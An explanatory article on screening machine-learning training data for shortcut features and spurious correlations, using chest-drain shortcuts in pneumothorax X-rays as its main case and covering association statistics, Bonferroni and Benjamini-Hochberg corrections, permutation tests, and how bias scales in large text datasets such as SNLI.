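# Screening training data for spurious correlations and shortcut features

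## What screening for shortcut features involves

A shortcut feature is an input property that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the label should measure, and that a model could learn to rely on. Examples can include the make of the scanner in medical images and the length of an answer in human preference data. Screening a dataset means searching for such features, testing how strongly they correlate with the label, and checking whether models trained on the data use them.

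A much-studied case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

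Doctors insert the drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

A performance gap between cases with and without drains does not prove that the network used the drain, because the cases with drains might be easier for another reason, such as a larger collapse. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, partly ruled this out by testing eight large pre-trained image models on small pneumothoraces only. When a drain was visible, the best model detected about 97% of cases. Without one, all eight did no better than guessing until the team trained them further. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*,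 provided more direct evidence by using an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from X-rays while leaving the drain in place. A classifier that scored 93.3% on the ordinary test set scored 17.9% on the edited images. A second model, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, still scored 81.7% on them, so poor editing does not explain the first model's fall.

The size of the effect varies. On a second public collection, CheXpert, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a model pre-trained on medical images and text. The problem also occurs in newer types of model. The model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*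 (2025), which explains its diagnoses in words, wrongly reported a pneumothorax in one case and gave the chest drain as evidence.

### Spurious correlations and where they come from

The drain is the feature, and its link to the diagnosis is a spurious correlation, which here means an association between a feature and the label that should not be expected to hold where the model will be used. Statisticians use the term more widely, for any correlation without causation, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise describes such a relationship as coincidental or confounded by an outside variable. In practice, machine learning researchers rarely use a causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 287 papers and found 12 that did, while in 126 the test was whether the correlation generalises to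 new data. They use the tide to show why causation is a poor guide. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other well and will continue to, although neither causes the other.

Spurious correlations have three origins, and the remedy depends on which is at work.

Some spurious correlations between a feature and the label arise by chance, as they will in any finite sample. For example, a rare word might occur in nine film reviews, eight of them favourable. Such patterns usually disappear in a fresh sample.

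Others result from collection bias, meaning how people gathered or labelled the data, and these persist in any further sample gathered the same way. Pérez-García and colleagues reproduced a notorious example by taking all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their X-rays without COVID-19 from another. A classifier could tell the sources apart by the markings on the film, and it scored 99.1%. After the researchers edited the signs of disease out of the positive images but kept the markings, its accuracy was 5.5%. Collection bias also affects text. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, negation words correlate with the label "contradiction" when crowdworkers wrote the sentences, but *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that they do not in text produced under more natural conditions.

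The third origin is an association that is real in the world but will fail where the model is used, such as the one between drains and pneumothorax. Every hospital that treats pneumothorax with drains will show this correlation, and better sampling will not remove it. It fails because the model's users want an answer before treatment starts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "world-induced" and "sampling-induced" correlations, though its formal definitions do not cover chance correlations in a finite sample. A real dataset can combine the two kinds, as when a hospital that X-rays its treated patients every day adds some collection bias to a correlation that already exists.

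### What a held-out test set exposes

The usual way to check a model is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches chance correlations, because a pattern that arose by luck in the training part is unlikely to recur in the test part, and a model that relied on it loses accuracy there.

A random split does not expose the other two kinds, because it copies them into both the training and test sets. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network trained on these images easily classified new images of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned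 location. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and data from the same source could not distinguish them. Gathering more of that data does not help either; Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

Even for chance correlations, checking on held-out data works only if the test part is independent of the training part, which it is not if both contain images of the same patient. *More slices, less truth*, on heart scans, reports that studies which split by image usually reach accuracies above 95%, against 60% to 90% for those which split by patient. Deleting exact duplicate files does not fix this, as *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* points out, because neighbouring slices of one scan are different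 files. The search for shortcut features also has to leave out the test part. A correlation that arose by chance in the whole dataset will tend to show up in both parts, so splitting the data afterwards does not really test a feature that was found by looking at all of it.

### Measuring an association

Nearly all the tests in a screen start from a table of counts. Li and colleagues drew a balanced set of 4,758 X-rays, half with a pneumothorax and half without, and reported how many in each group showed a chest tube:

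| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,753 | 626 | 2,379 |
| No pneumothorax | 266 | 2,113 | 2,379 |
| Total | 2,019 | 2,739 | 4,758 |

The conditional probability of the label given the feature is the simplest summary. Of the 2,019 images with a tube, 1,753 (87%) show a pneumothorax, compared with 23% of those without a tube. The odds ratio divides the odds of pneumothorax with a tube (1,753 to 266, about 6.6) by the odds without one (626 to 2,113, about 0.30), which gives 22.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

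Correlation measures the association on a scale from −1 to 1. If the four inner cells are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the rows, the correlation is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals. Here it is 0.63. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a tube leaves 0.685 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.315 bits. Unlike correlation, mutual information applies unchanged to features and labels with more than two values.

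A z-score measures how many standard deviations a count is from the value expected if tube and pneumothorax were unrelated. The expected number of images in the top left cell would then be 2,019 × 2,379 / 4,758 = 1,009.5, with a standard deviation of about 17. The actual count is 743.5 higher, so the z-score is 43.6. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the expected one when no association exists. It is about 0.05 for a z-score of 2 and below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for 43.6. Both the z-score and the p-value assume that each image is an independent example.

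The AUC from the opening case can also be calculated for a single feature. Suppose we pick one image with a pneumothorax and one without, guess that the one with the tube is the positive, and choose at random when both or neither have one. The guess is right 81% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.81. On the same data, a simple classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, scored 0.870, only 0.06 higher than a rule that ignores the lungs.

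These statistics measure different things, so a screen that reports only one of them can mislead. Z-scores and p-values depend on the amount of data as well as the strength of an association. With a tenth of the images and the same proportions, the z-score would fall to 13.8, but the odds ratio would still be 22.2. Some measures also depend on class balance. If there were ten times as many images without a pneumothorax, and the same share of them showed tubes, the probability of pneumothorax given a tube would drop from 87% to 40% and the correlation from 0.63 to 0.48, but the odds ratio and the AUC would not change.

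A measure of how strongly a feature is tied to a label can be no more accurate than the record of the feature. The counts that Pedersen and colleagues give for their drain analysis yield an odds ratio of only 2.1. People had marked the drains on images with a pneumothorax, but another neural network had marked them on the rest. The researchers examined five images closely and found a visible drain in three that were labeled as having none. If drains were often missed in the images without a pneumothorax, the true odds ratio is even lower, but five images are too few to show whether they were, or to rule out errors in the other direction.

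### Why the intended task decides

These numbers cannot establish that a correlation is spurious, because that depends on the task. If a hospital wants to count how many of its stored X-rays show patients under treatment for pneumothorax, the tube is what the model should look for, even though the table and its odds ratio of 22.2 are unchanged. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The watery background is a shortcut when the task is to recognise the kind of bird, but it is relevant when the task is to recognise the habitat, and the bird is then the shortcut.

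Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues against relying on the competency assumption, the rule that no single word should predict a label at all. Individual features correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so the rule would flag nearly everything, and picking out the correlations that threaten a model would still take knowledge of the subject. He also shows that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing it would leave the label as it was, and that changing a feature can alter the label even if the two are uncorrelated. Some features that correlate with a label also help determine it, and training a model to ignore them would make it worse. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence often changes whether it contradicts another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this type are the more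 common ones in language tasks.

### The steps of a screen

A screen therefore begins with a decision about the task, and the statistics come later.

1. Write down what the label should measure and where the model will run. For the chest X-rays that might be "air between lung and chest wall, in patients nobody has treated yet". The second half of that sentence is what makes the drain a problem.

2. List the candidate features, the properties that the screen will test. Recorded facts such as scanner and hospital are the easy ones. A list drawn up in advance omits whatever its makers did not think of, so it helps to look at a model's errors as well, which is how the drain came to light. Software can do some of the looking. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images automatically by their internal representation in the network, 84% of the images in a low-error group had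 drains, against 17% in a high-error group. The same method separated very little on a dataset of limb X-rays.

3. Test each candidate for association with the label, and report the strength of the association alongside the p-value.

4. Correct for the number of tests and for dependence among the examples and features. Candidates that survive are flagged features. It is worth running the whole procedure on data known to contain no shortcut. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, did so for a software package that searches for shortcuts in the internal representations of medical image models, and three of its detection methods raised an alarm every time. Without those three, the agreement among methods that a patient's sex was detectable in CheXpert images fell from between 6 and 8 out of 13 to between 3 and 5 out of 10.

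5. Check whether a trained model uses the flagged feature, for example by editing the feature in or out. Only then does it count as an exploited feature. For images it helps to know in advance both the utility of an attribute (how much it tells about the label) and its detectability (how well the input reveals it), since a model cannot exploit what it cannot detect.

6. Repair the data or the training. For drains the obvious repair is to add images with a drain and no pneumothorax, but these can be scarce: they made up 1% of the dataset that Pérez-García and colleagues used, and their real test set had 16.

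7. Screen again with the same tests, as Cajas and colleagues do after each repair, and look at new candidates too. Images brought in from another hospital to balance the drains may carry that hospital's markings.

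## Allowing for chance correlations when many features are tested

A screen that tests thousands of candidate features will find some that seem connected to the label, even if none of them really are. The strength of these chance correlations depends mainly on the number of features and the number of examples. Anyone running a screen knows both numbers, so they can work out how strong the correlations would be by chance alone before deciding which features to flag.

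### The largest correlation that luck produces

Suppose a dataset has *n* independent examples and *p* candidate features that are unrelated to the label and to one another. Each feature's sample correlation with the label will still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.13 for 60 examples.

For large *n* this variation follows a normal distribution closely, and the probability of landing more than *t* standard deviations from zero, in either direction, falls off roughly as e^(−*t*²/2). Among *p* features we should therefore expect about *p* × e^(−*t*²/2) beyond *t*. The largest of them will be somewhere near the point where this expected number drops to one. Setting *p* × e^(−*t*²/2) = 1 gives *t* = √(2 ln *p*), and multiplying by the standard deviation gives

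largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln *p* / *n*).

Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, prove this for independent, normally distributed features when ln *p* is small compared with √*n*. With only 60 examples, the formula gives somewhat high values because e^(−*t*²/2) overstates how often a normal variable lands that far out, by a factor of about five for 800 features. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, derive a distribution of the maximum that also holds for small samples. The last column below uses this distribution.

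| Examples (*n*) | Features (*p*) | √(2 ln *p* / *n*) | Median of the largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 800 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 6,400 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 550,000 | 28,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A correlation of 0.45 is unremarkable when it is the strongest of 800 candidate features in a sample of 60, though it would impress most people on its own. About one such dataset in twenty would produce a correlation of 0.5 or more by chance.

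The number of features matters much less than the number of examples, since only its logarithm enters the formula. Going from 800 features to 6,400 raises the formula's value by about 15%, and 19 more examples would cancel that increase. Halving the largest chance correlation takes four times as many examples. The third row has roughly the dimensions of SNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, with each distinct word as a feature. At that size, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a correlation above 0.01. In the balanced set of 4,758 X-rays, where chest tubes had a correlation of 0.63 with pneumothorax, the largest chance correlation among a million irrelevant features would be only about 0.08.

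### Combinations of features

A model can also combine features, and combinations match the label by chance far more easily than single features do. If four features each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label and are uncorrelated with one another, their best weighted sum has a correlation of √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8 with the label. With 6,400 features, there are also about 70 trillion possible sets of four.

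In *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (2014), Fan, Han and Liu simulated this with 60 examples and either 800 or 6,400 independent normal variables, drawing 1,000 datasets for each setting. They took the first variable as the target and recorded its largest correlation with any other variable and with any combination of four others. The largest single-variable correlation rose with the number of variables, as the formula predicts. With 6,400 variables, the largest four-variable correlation was so high that they call the target practically indistinguishable from the combination. They point out that if the target were a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes would predict the disease about as well.

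In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) derived the distribution of this maximum. For independent features and a large sample, *n* times the squared correlation of the best *s* of *p* features behaves like the sum of the *s* largest of *p* squared standard normal variables. Real features are rarely independent, so they also give a simulation method that keeps the features unchanged, replaces the label with random numbers, finds the best *s* features for predicting those numbers, and repeats this many times.

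In one study of gene activity in 90 people, researchers looked for predictors of one gene's activity among 47,292 other measurements. The lasso, a standard selection method, picked 25 predictors that together had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. That was no better than chance, because the best four predictors of random numbers had a median correlation of 0.73 with them, and the best 23 had 0.99. With three predictors selected, the correlation with the gene was 0.701, just above the 0.690 that chance exceeds one time in ten. No larger selection passed that threshold for its size.

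This standard is demanding because it compares the chosen predictors with the best that an exhaustive search could find in noise. Predictors that fall short of it may still be relevant. When Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated data with four real predictors among 400 features and 100 examples, the fit failed to beat chance in 40% to 70% of datasets, depending on how closely the features were related. With 160 examples, it failed in 2.5% to 20% of datasets.

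### Why text keeps producing chance correlations

For a fixed list of features, chance correlations almost stop mattering once a dataset is large, as the figure of 0.006 for a dataset the size of SNLI suggests. But the list of words to test grows with the dataset, because longer texts contain more distinct words. Under Heaps' law, an empirical rule, vocabulary grows as a power of the length of the text. For English the power is often near one half, so a text 100 times as long has about ten times as many distinct words. Most of these words are rare, and commonly around half of them occur only once.

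The probability that a rare word matches a label by chance depends on how many examples contain the word, however large the dataset is. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and 10,000 words that each occur in exactly five examples, with no real association between the words and the labels. The probability that all five examples of a given word have the first label is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and it is the same for the second label. About 1 in 16 of the words, or 625, will therefore occur with only one label and seem to be perfect predictors.

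If the dataset grows tenfold, those 10,000 words will each occur in about 50 examples, and almost none will still have only one label. But the larger dataset will also contain new rare words. If vocabulary grows with the square root of dataset size, it will be about 3.2 times as large. If the same share of words occurs in exactly five examples, about 2,000 of them will have only one label by chance.

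The correlation coefficient hides these words. A word that appears in five of 550,000 examples, always with the same label, has a correlation of √(5/550,000) = 0.003 with it, half the size of the largest chance correlation in the table. Its conditional probability is 100%. A screen that ranks words by conditional probability will put hundreds of accidents at the top of its list. *Competency Problems* (2021), which tests SNLI against the competency assumption, makes a related objection to ranking by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more common a label is when the word is present. With balanced labels that ranking is the same as the ranking by conditional probability, and it ignores how often each word occurs. The paper uses a z-score for this reason:

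*z* = (share of the word's examples that have the label − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of times the word occurs and *p*₀ is the share expected without any association, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. For a word seen only a few times, the z-score still overstates the evidence for an association. If a word occurs five times, always with one particular label out of three, then *z* = 3.16, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0016 under the normal distribution, but the true probability is (1/3)⁵ = 0.0041. An exact binomial test avoids this error by adding up the probabilities of counts at least as extreme as the one observed.

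One rare word does little damage because it affects few examples. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test set for judging whether common-sense statements are plausible, uses this argument to play down the words its own screen flagged. Many rare words together can matter more. For example, 625 words with five examples each affect up to 3,125 training examples, and a model that memorises them gains accuracy in training that it will lose on new text.

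### Correcting for the number of tests

At a p-value threshold of 0.01, each test of a feature with no association has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Testing 28,000 words against three labels takes 84,000 tests, so even a dataset with no associations would produce about 840 false alarms. The three tests for a word are related, since a word that is too common with one label must be too rare with another, but this does not change the expected total.

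The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction.

1. Count the tests, including those for features that somebody tried and dropped. Here there are 84,000.
2. Choose the acceptable probability of even one false alarm in the whole screen, such as 0.01.
3. Divide the second number by the first, and flag only features whose p-value is below the result, here 0.00000012.

It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, no matter how the tests depend on one another. It does not correct p-values that are already wrong, for example because the same patient appears in many images.

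The correction raises the required z-score only from 2.6 to 5.3. Adding every pair of words to the list would raise the number of tests to over a billion and the required z-score to about 6.8. The correction affects rare features most. With three equally common labels, a word must occur at least 15 times to pass the corrected exact test, even if all its occurrences have the same label.

*Competency Problems* applied the correction to SNLI, dividing 0.01 by the 28,000 words, and still found far more words associated with a label than chance can explain. *CKBP v2* ran the same test on its 3,852 words, ignored any that occurred fewer than 20 times, and flagged 83. Without the correction, the test could have produced about 39 false alarms; with it, the expected number is at most 0.01 per label tested. A minimum count is a sensible addition because it depends only on how often a word occurs, not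 on which labels it occurs with, and so does not bias the remaining tests. A screen that applies it first can also divide by the smaller number of words left.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than most screens need. Fan, Han and Liu note that geneticists, who test thousands of genes at a time, have moved to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is at or below *k* × *q* / *m*, where *q* is the false discovery rate the user will accept. It then flags the *k* features with the smallest p-values.

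Here is an invented example with ten tests and *q* = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The procedure flags the first five features. It includes the fourth, even though that feature's p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth feature's p-value is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005, would flag two features, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would flag six.

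The limits cap the estimated share of false alarms among the flagged features. If a screen of 10 features flags everything with a p-value of 0.024 or less, chance should produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false alarms. The screen has flagged five features, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.24/5 = 4.8%, just within the 5% allowed. Adding the sixth feature would raise it to 0.41/6 = 6.8%. Similarly, if 2,000 of the 84,000 word tests had p-values below 0.001, chance would account for about 84 of them, or 4.2%.

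Which correction to use depends on what happens to the flagged features. Bonferroni's stricter control of false positives suits someone who intends to announce that a particular word is an artefact of a public dataset. If the flagged features go on to a second check, such as whether a trained model uses them, a few false alarms do little harm and a missed shortcut could do more, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the better choice. Unlike Bonferroni's, however, its guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence between the tests.

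### Shuffling the labels

Both corrections need p-values that are accurate far out in the tail of a distribution, where approximations are least accurate. A permutation test avoids these approximations by shuffling the dataset's labels and measuring the correlations that arise by chance.

1. Calculate the chosen statistic, such as the z-score, for every feature, and keep the results.
2. Shuffle the labels at random among the examples. This destroys any association between features and labels but leaves the features untouched, including how rare they are and how they go together.
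3. Calculate the statistic for every feature again, and write down only the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 1,000 times.
5. Flag the features whose original value exceeds all but the top 5% of the recorded maxima. A feature's corrected p-value is (1 + the number of maxima at least as large as its value) / 1,001.

Recording the maximum corrects for the number of tests. With 1,000 shuffles, a feature compared only with its own shuffled values could not have a p-value below about 0.001, which is far above Bonferroni's threshold for 84,000 tests. Using the maximum also accounts for overlap between features. If 500 of the words nearly always appear together, they create little more than one opportunity for a chance correlation, but Bonferroni counts them as 500 separate tests. Gong and colleagues also use a permutation test when features are related in ways their formula does not cover.

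Fan, Han and Liu used shuffling to check for chance correlations in data on the activity of 12,719 genes in 148 samples from prostate cancer patients. They predicted one gene's activity from that of 37 others, then measured how strongly the prediction errors correlated with each of the remaining genes. With so many genes, some large correlations would be expected by chance. But large correlations were rarer after the team shuffled the data, so chance did not explain all those in the original.

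Every choice that depended on the labels has to be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. If an analyst picked the best 25 features and then tested the combination, each shuffle must include a new search for the best 25. Otherwise, the test compares a selected result with unselected ones. Shuffling also treats the examples as interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten images of each patient, moving labels between individual images creates combinations that could never have occurred, and the test then underestimates how strong a correlation chance can produce.

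A shuffled dataset can also serve as the shortcut-free data on which to try out the whole screen.

### Testing again on data that the search did not use

Corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but this also excludes real but weak associations. Fan, Guo and Hao illustrate how a chance correlation can be stronger than a weak real one, using an outcome that depends strongly on one variable, weakly on a second, and otherwise on noise. With many irrelevant variables, one may well have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, and a selection method may choose it ahead of the second variable.

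Their remedy is to split the data at random, choose the variables on one half and estimate their effects on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This works for the same reason that a held-out test set catches chance correlations. They designed the method to estimate the amount of noise, but the same split works for a screen. If the first half produces the 840 false alarms expected at the 0.01 level, testing those features again at the same level on the second half would leave about eight. Alternatively, a Bonferroni correction on the second half would divide the significance level by only 840, which lowers the required z-score from 5.3 to 4.4.

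Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample in each half. An association with a z-score of 6 in the full data will have a z-score of about 4.2 in half of it, so it would pass the test on the full data but fail the test on the split data. A split is therefore useful mainly when the search is so open-ended that nobody can count the tests, for instance when people have read through examples looking for patterns. A random split does not protect against collection bias.

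### Must large databases contain spurious correlations?

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), Calude and Longo argue that very large databases must contain arbitrary regularities, and that most of these are spurious. They were arguing against the idea, popularised by a former editor of *Wired*, that correlations can replace scientific theories if there is enough data. Their argument relies on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some pattern in it becomes unavoidable.

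One of their examples is the string 01100110, in which no three equal digits are equally spaced. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a triple: if the digit is 0, positions 1, 5 and 9 all hold 0, and if it is 1, positions 3, 6 and 9 all hold 1. In fact, all 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a triple. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern, as long as the string is long enough.

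Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any one of the six must either know at least three of the others or be a stranger to at least three. If the person knows three, either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with that person, or none do and the three are mutual strangers. The same argument works if the person is a stranger to three. More generally, for any rule that sorts groups of records of a given size into a fixed number of classes, a large enough database contains a set of records, as large as one likes, in which every such group falls into the same class.

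These patterns must also occur in random data, so Calude and Longo call them spurious, defining a spurious correlation as one that appears in a randomly generated database. This definition is narrower than the one used for shortcut features, and it doesn't cover collection bias. They argue that most correlations are spurious because nearly all long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 digits can be compressed by 13.6%.

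The mathematics is sound, but the last step does not apply to real data, because it counts every possible string equally and real files are not drawn evenly from all possible strings. The 13.6% figure is itself the average saving that Calude and Longo quote from a comparison of file compression programs. If ordinary files routinely shrink by an amount that almost no random string could, they are not typical strings, and we can infer little about how many of their correlations are spurious from the fact that most strings are random.

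The guarantees also require enormous amounts of data. The proven upper limit on the length a string needs to guarantee *k* equally spaced equal digits is a tower of exponentials. The much smaller upper limit that mathematicians conjecture, 2^(*k*²), is about 10³⁰ digits for a pattern of ten. The real lengths may be shorter, but these limits guarantee little for a dataset of ordinary size.

In *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2019) tried to measure the correlations that any large dataset must contain. They represent a dataset as a network in which each pair of items is either linked or not, and count the groups of three items in which all the pairs are linked or none are. Goodman proved in 1959 that these groups must make up at least about a quarter of all groups of three in any large network. Pawliuk and Waddell propose that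 only the excess over this minimum can be meaningful.

The method was applied to trade between 214 countries, with each country linked to its five largest sources of imports and five largest export markets. Uniform triangles made up 85.0% of the total, against a required minimum of 24.7%. The significance test gave a p-value of about 0.25, so it could not rule out a random network, even though the excess looks huge.

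Most of the excess arises because links are rare. The network has 1,363 links among 22,791 pairs of countries, or 6%. If the same number of links were placed at random, about 83% of triangles would be uniform, nearly all because none of the three countries were linked. The fully linked triangles are more informative. They made up 0.2% of the total, about ten times the share expected if links were random, but they are too few to affect the overall count. In a second application, to votes in the US Congress, the share of uniform triangles ranged from 27% to 100%, depending on how many votes a pair could differ on and still count as similar.

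A screen has to compare its findings with what chance would typically produce, which is usually far more than the mathematical minimum. The permutation test makes this comparison and works for any statistic, including a count of triangles.

A deeper limitation is that Ramsey-type theorems prove that some pattern exists without identifying it, and the pattern need not relate to a label or continue beyond the data. Any string of nine binary digits must contain three equal digits at equally spaced positions. In 011001100, for example, positions 1, 5 and 9 all hold 0. If the digits came from tossing a coin, the chance that position 13 also holds 0 is still one half. A fresh string of nine digits will again contain such a triple, but probably in different positions, so a model that had learned to predict zeros at 1, 5 and 9 would do no better than guessing.

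## Telling large biases from small ones in large datasets

Chance correlations shrink as a dataset grows, but correlations caused by collection bias do not. If the people who write a set of reviews slightly favour a word in the positive ones, the word's correlation with the label settles at a fixed value, and collecting a million more reviews from the same people only makes the estimate of that value more precise. A large dataset can therefore contain thousands of features with a real association to the label, most of them weak. Significance tests can confirm that these associations exist, but screening requires another way to decide which ones are large enough to matter.

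### Real correlations that nobody intended

Fan, Han and Liu describe a related problem in regression, which they call incidental endogeneity. A regression predicts an outcome from some variables and treats whatever they don't explain as noise. Most methods assume that this noise is uncorrelated with every variable in the dataset. Collecting more variables makes it more likely that some will break this assumption, because they really are correlated with something the regression left out. Fan, Han and Liu compare a chance correlation to two unrelated people who look alike, and incidental endogeneity to bumping into an acquaintance. Both happen easily in a big city, but only the second reflects a real connection. The causes they list include selection bias and measurement error, which are more likely when data is pooled from several sources.

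The evidence is the prostate cancer data in which shuffling made large correlations rarer. The gene to be predicted was DDR1, which helps cells communicate with their surroundings and has a known link to prostate cancer. The comparison does not identify the genes responsible for the excess of large correlations. It also does not show whether the excess comes from pooling samples from public archives or from real biology that the regression missed.

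With only 148 samples, a bias has to be strong to stand out. For 12,718 other genes, the formula for the largest correlation expected by chance gives about 0.36. For a dataset the size of SNLI, it gives 0.006, so even very slight biases become visible.

### How a small bias becomes significant

*Competency Problems* analyzes what happens to a bias as the dataset grows. It starts from the competency assumption, which for two labels means that p(*y*|*x*) = 0.5 for every feature *x*, so both labels should be equally common among the examples that contain any given word. The assumption is made because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what a word contributes, so the information about the label lies in how words combine.

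The paper then models human bias as rejection sampling:

1. A person draws an example from an ideal source in which the competency assumption holds.
2. If the example contains a particular word, say "amazing", and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again.
3. The person keeps every other example.

Half the draws that contain "amazing" are positive, and the person keeps all of them. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a share 1 − *r* of those. The probability that a kept example with the word is positive is therefore

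p(*y*|*x*) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

This value is 0.5 when there is no bias and rises to 1 when the person rejects every negative example with the word. The paper claims only that the result is a reasonable first approximation to the biases researchers have found, not that people really compose datasets this way.

The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so more data of the same kind will not bring the probability back to 0.5. If *n* examples contain the word, the observed share of positive ones varies around 1/(2 − *r*) with variance (1 − *r*) / ((2 − *r*)²*n*). More data reduces this variance, and the observed share closes in on the biased value. (The paper prints the fraction multiplying 1/*n* squared, which for a small bias would make the standard deviation about half what it should be. Its significance test uses the correct variance.)

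Suppose *r* = 0.1, so that the person rejects one in ten of the negative examples with "amazing". The probability becomes 1/1.9 = 0.526. To flag the word, the paper's z-test has to find a share that is significantly above 0.5. With a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words at the 0.01 level, the z-score must exceed about 4.96. (This is lower than the 5.3 calculated earlier because it counts one test per word, not three, and looks for deviations in one direction only.)

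| Occurrences of the word | Expected share positive | Range containing 95% of observed shares | Expected z-score | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.526 | 0.495 to 0.557 | 1.7 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 8,900 | 0.526 | 0.516 to 0.537 | 5.0 | About one half |
| 100,000 | 0.526 | 0.523 to 0.529 | 16.6 | Almost 1 |

The bias is the same in all three rows, but the test will almost certainly miss it at 1,000 occurrences and almost certainly give overwhelming evidence of it at 100,000. For other values of *r*, the expected z-score reaches the threshold at about (4.96 × (2 − *r*)/*r*)² occurrences, which is about 220 for *r* = 0.5 and 970,000 for *r* = 0.01. Among small biases, one that is ten times weaker therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many occurrences to detect.

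All this assumes that new examples come from the same process. Adding more writers can weaken a bias, because the habits of different people may partly cancel out. *Competency Problems* suggests this without a formal proof, and notes that habits everyone shares, such as those the task instructions encourage, will remain.

### Results on SNLI

The test uses a baseline of 1/3 for SNLI, which would not suit a dataset where some labels are more common than others. Only about 22% of the statements in *CKBP v2* are plausible, so its screen used each label's overall share as the baseline.

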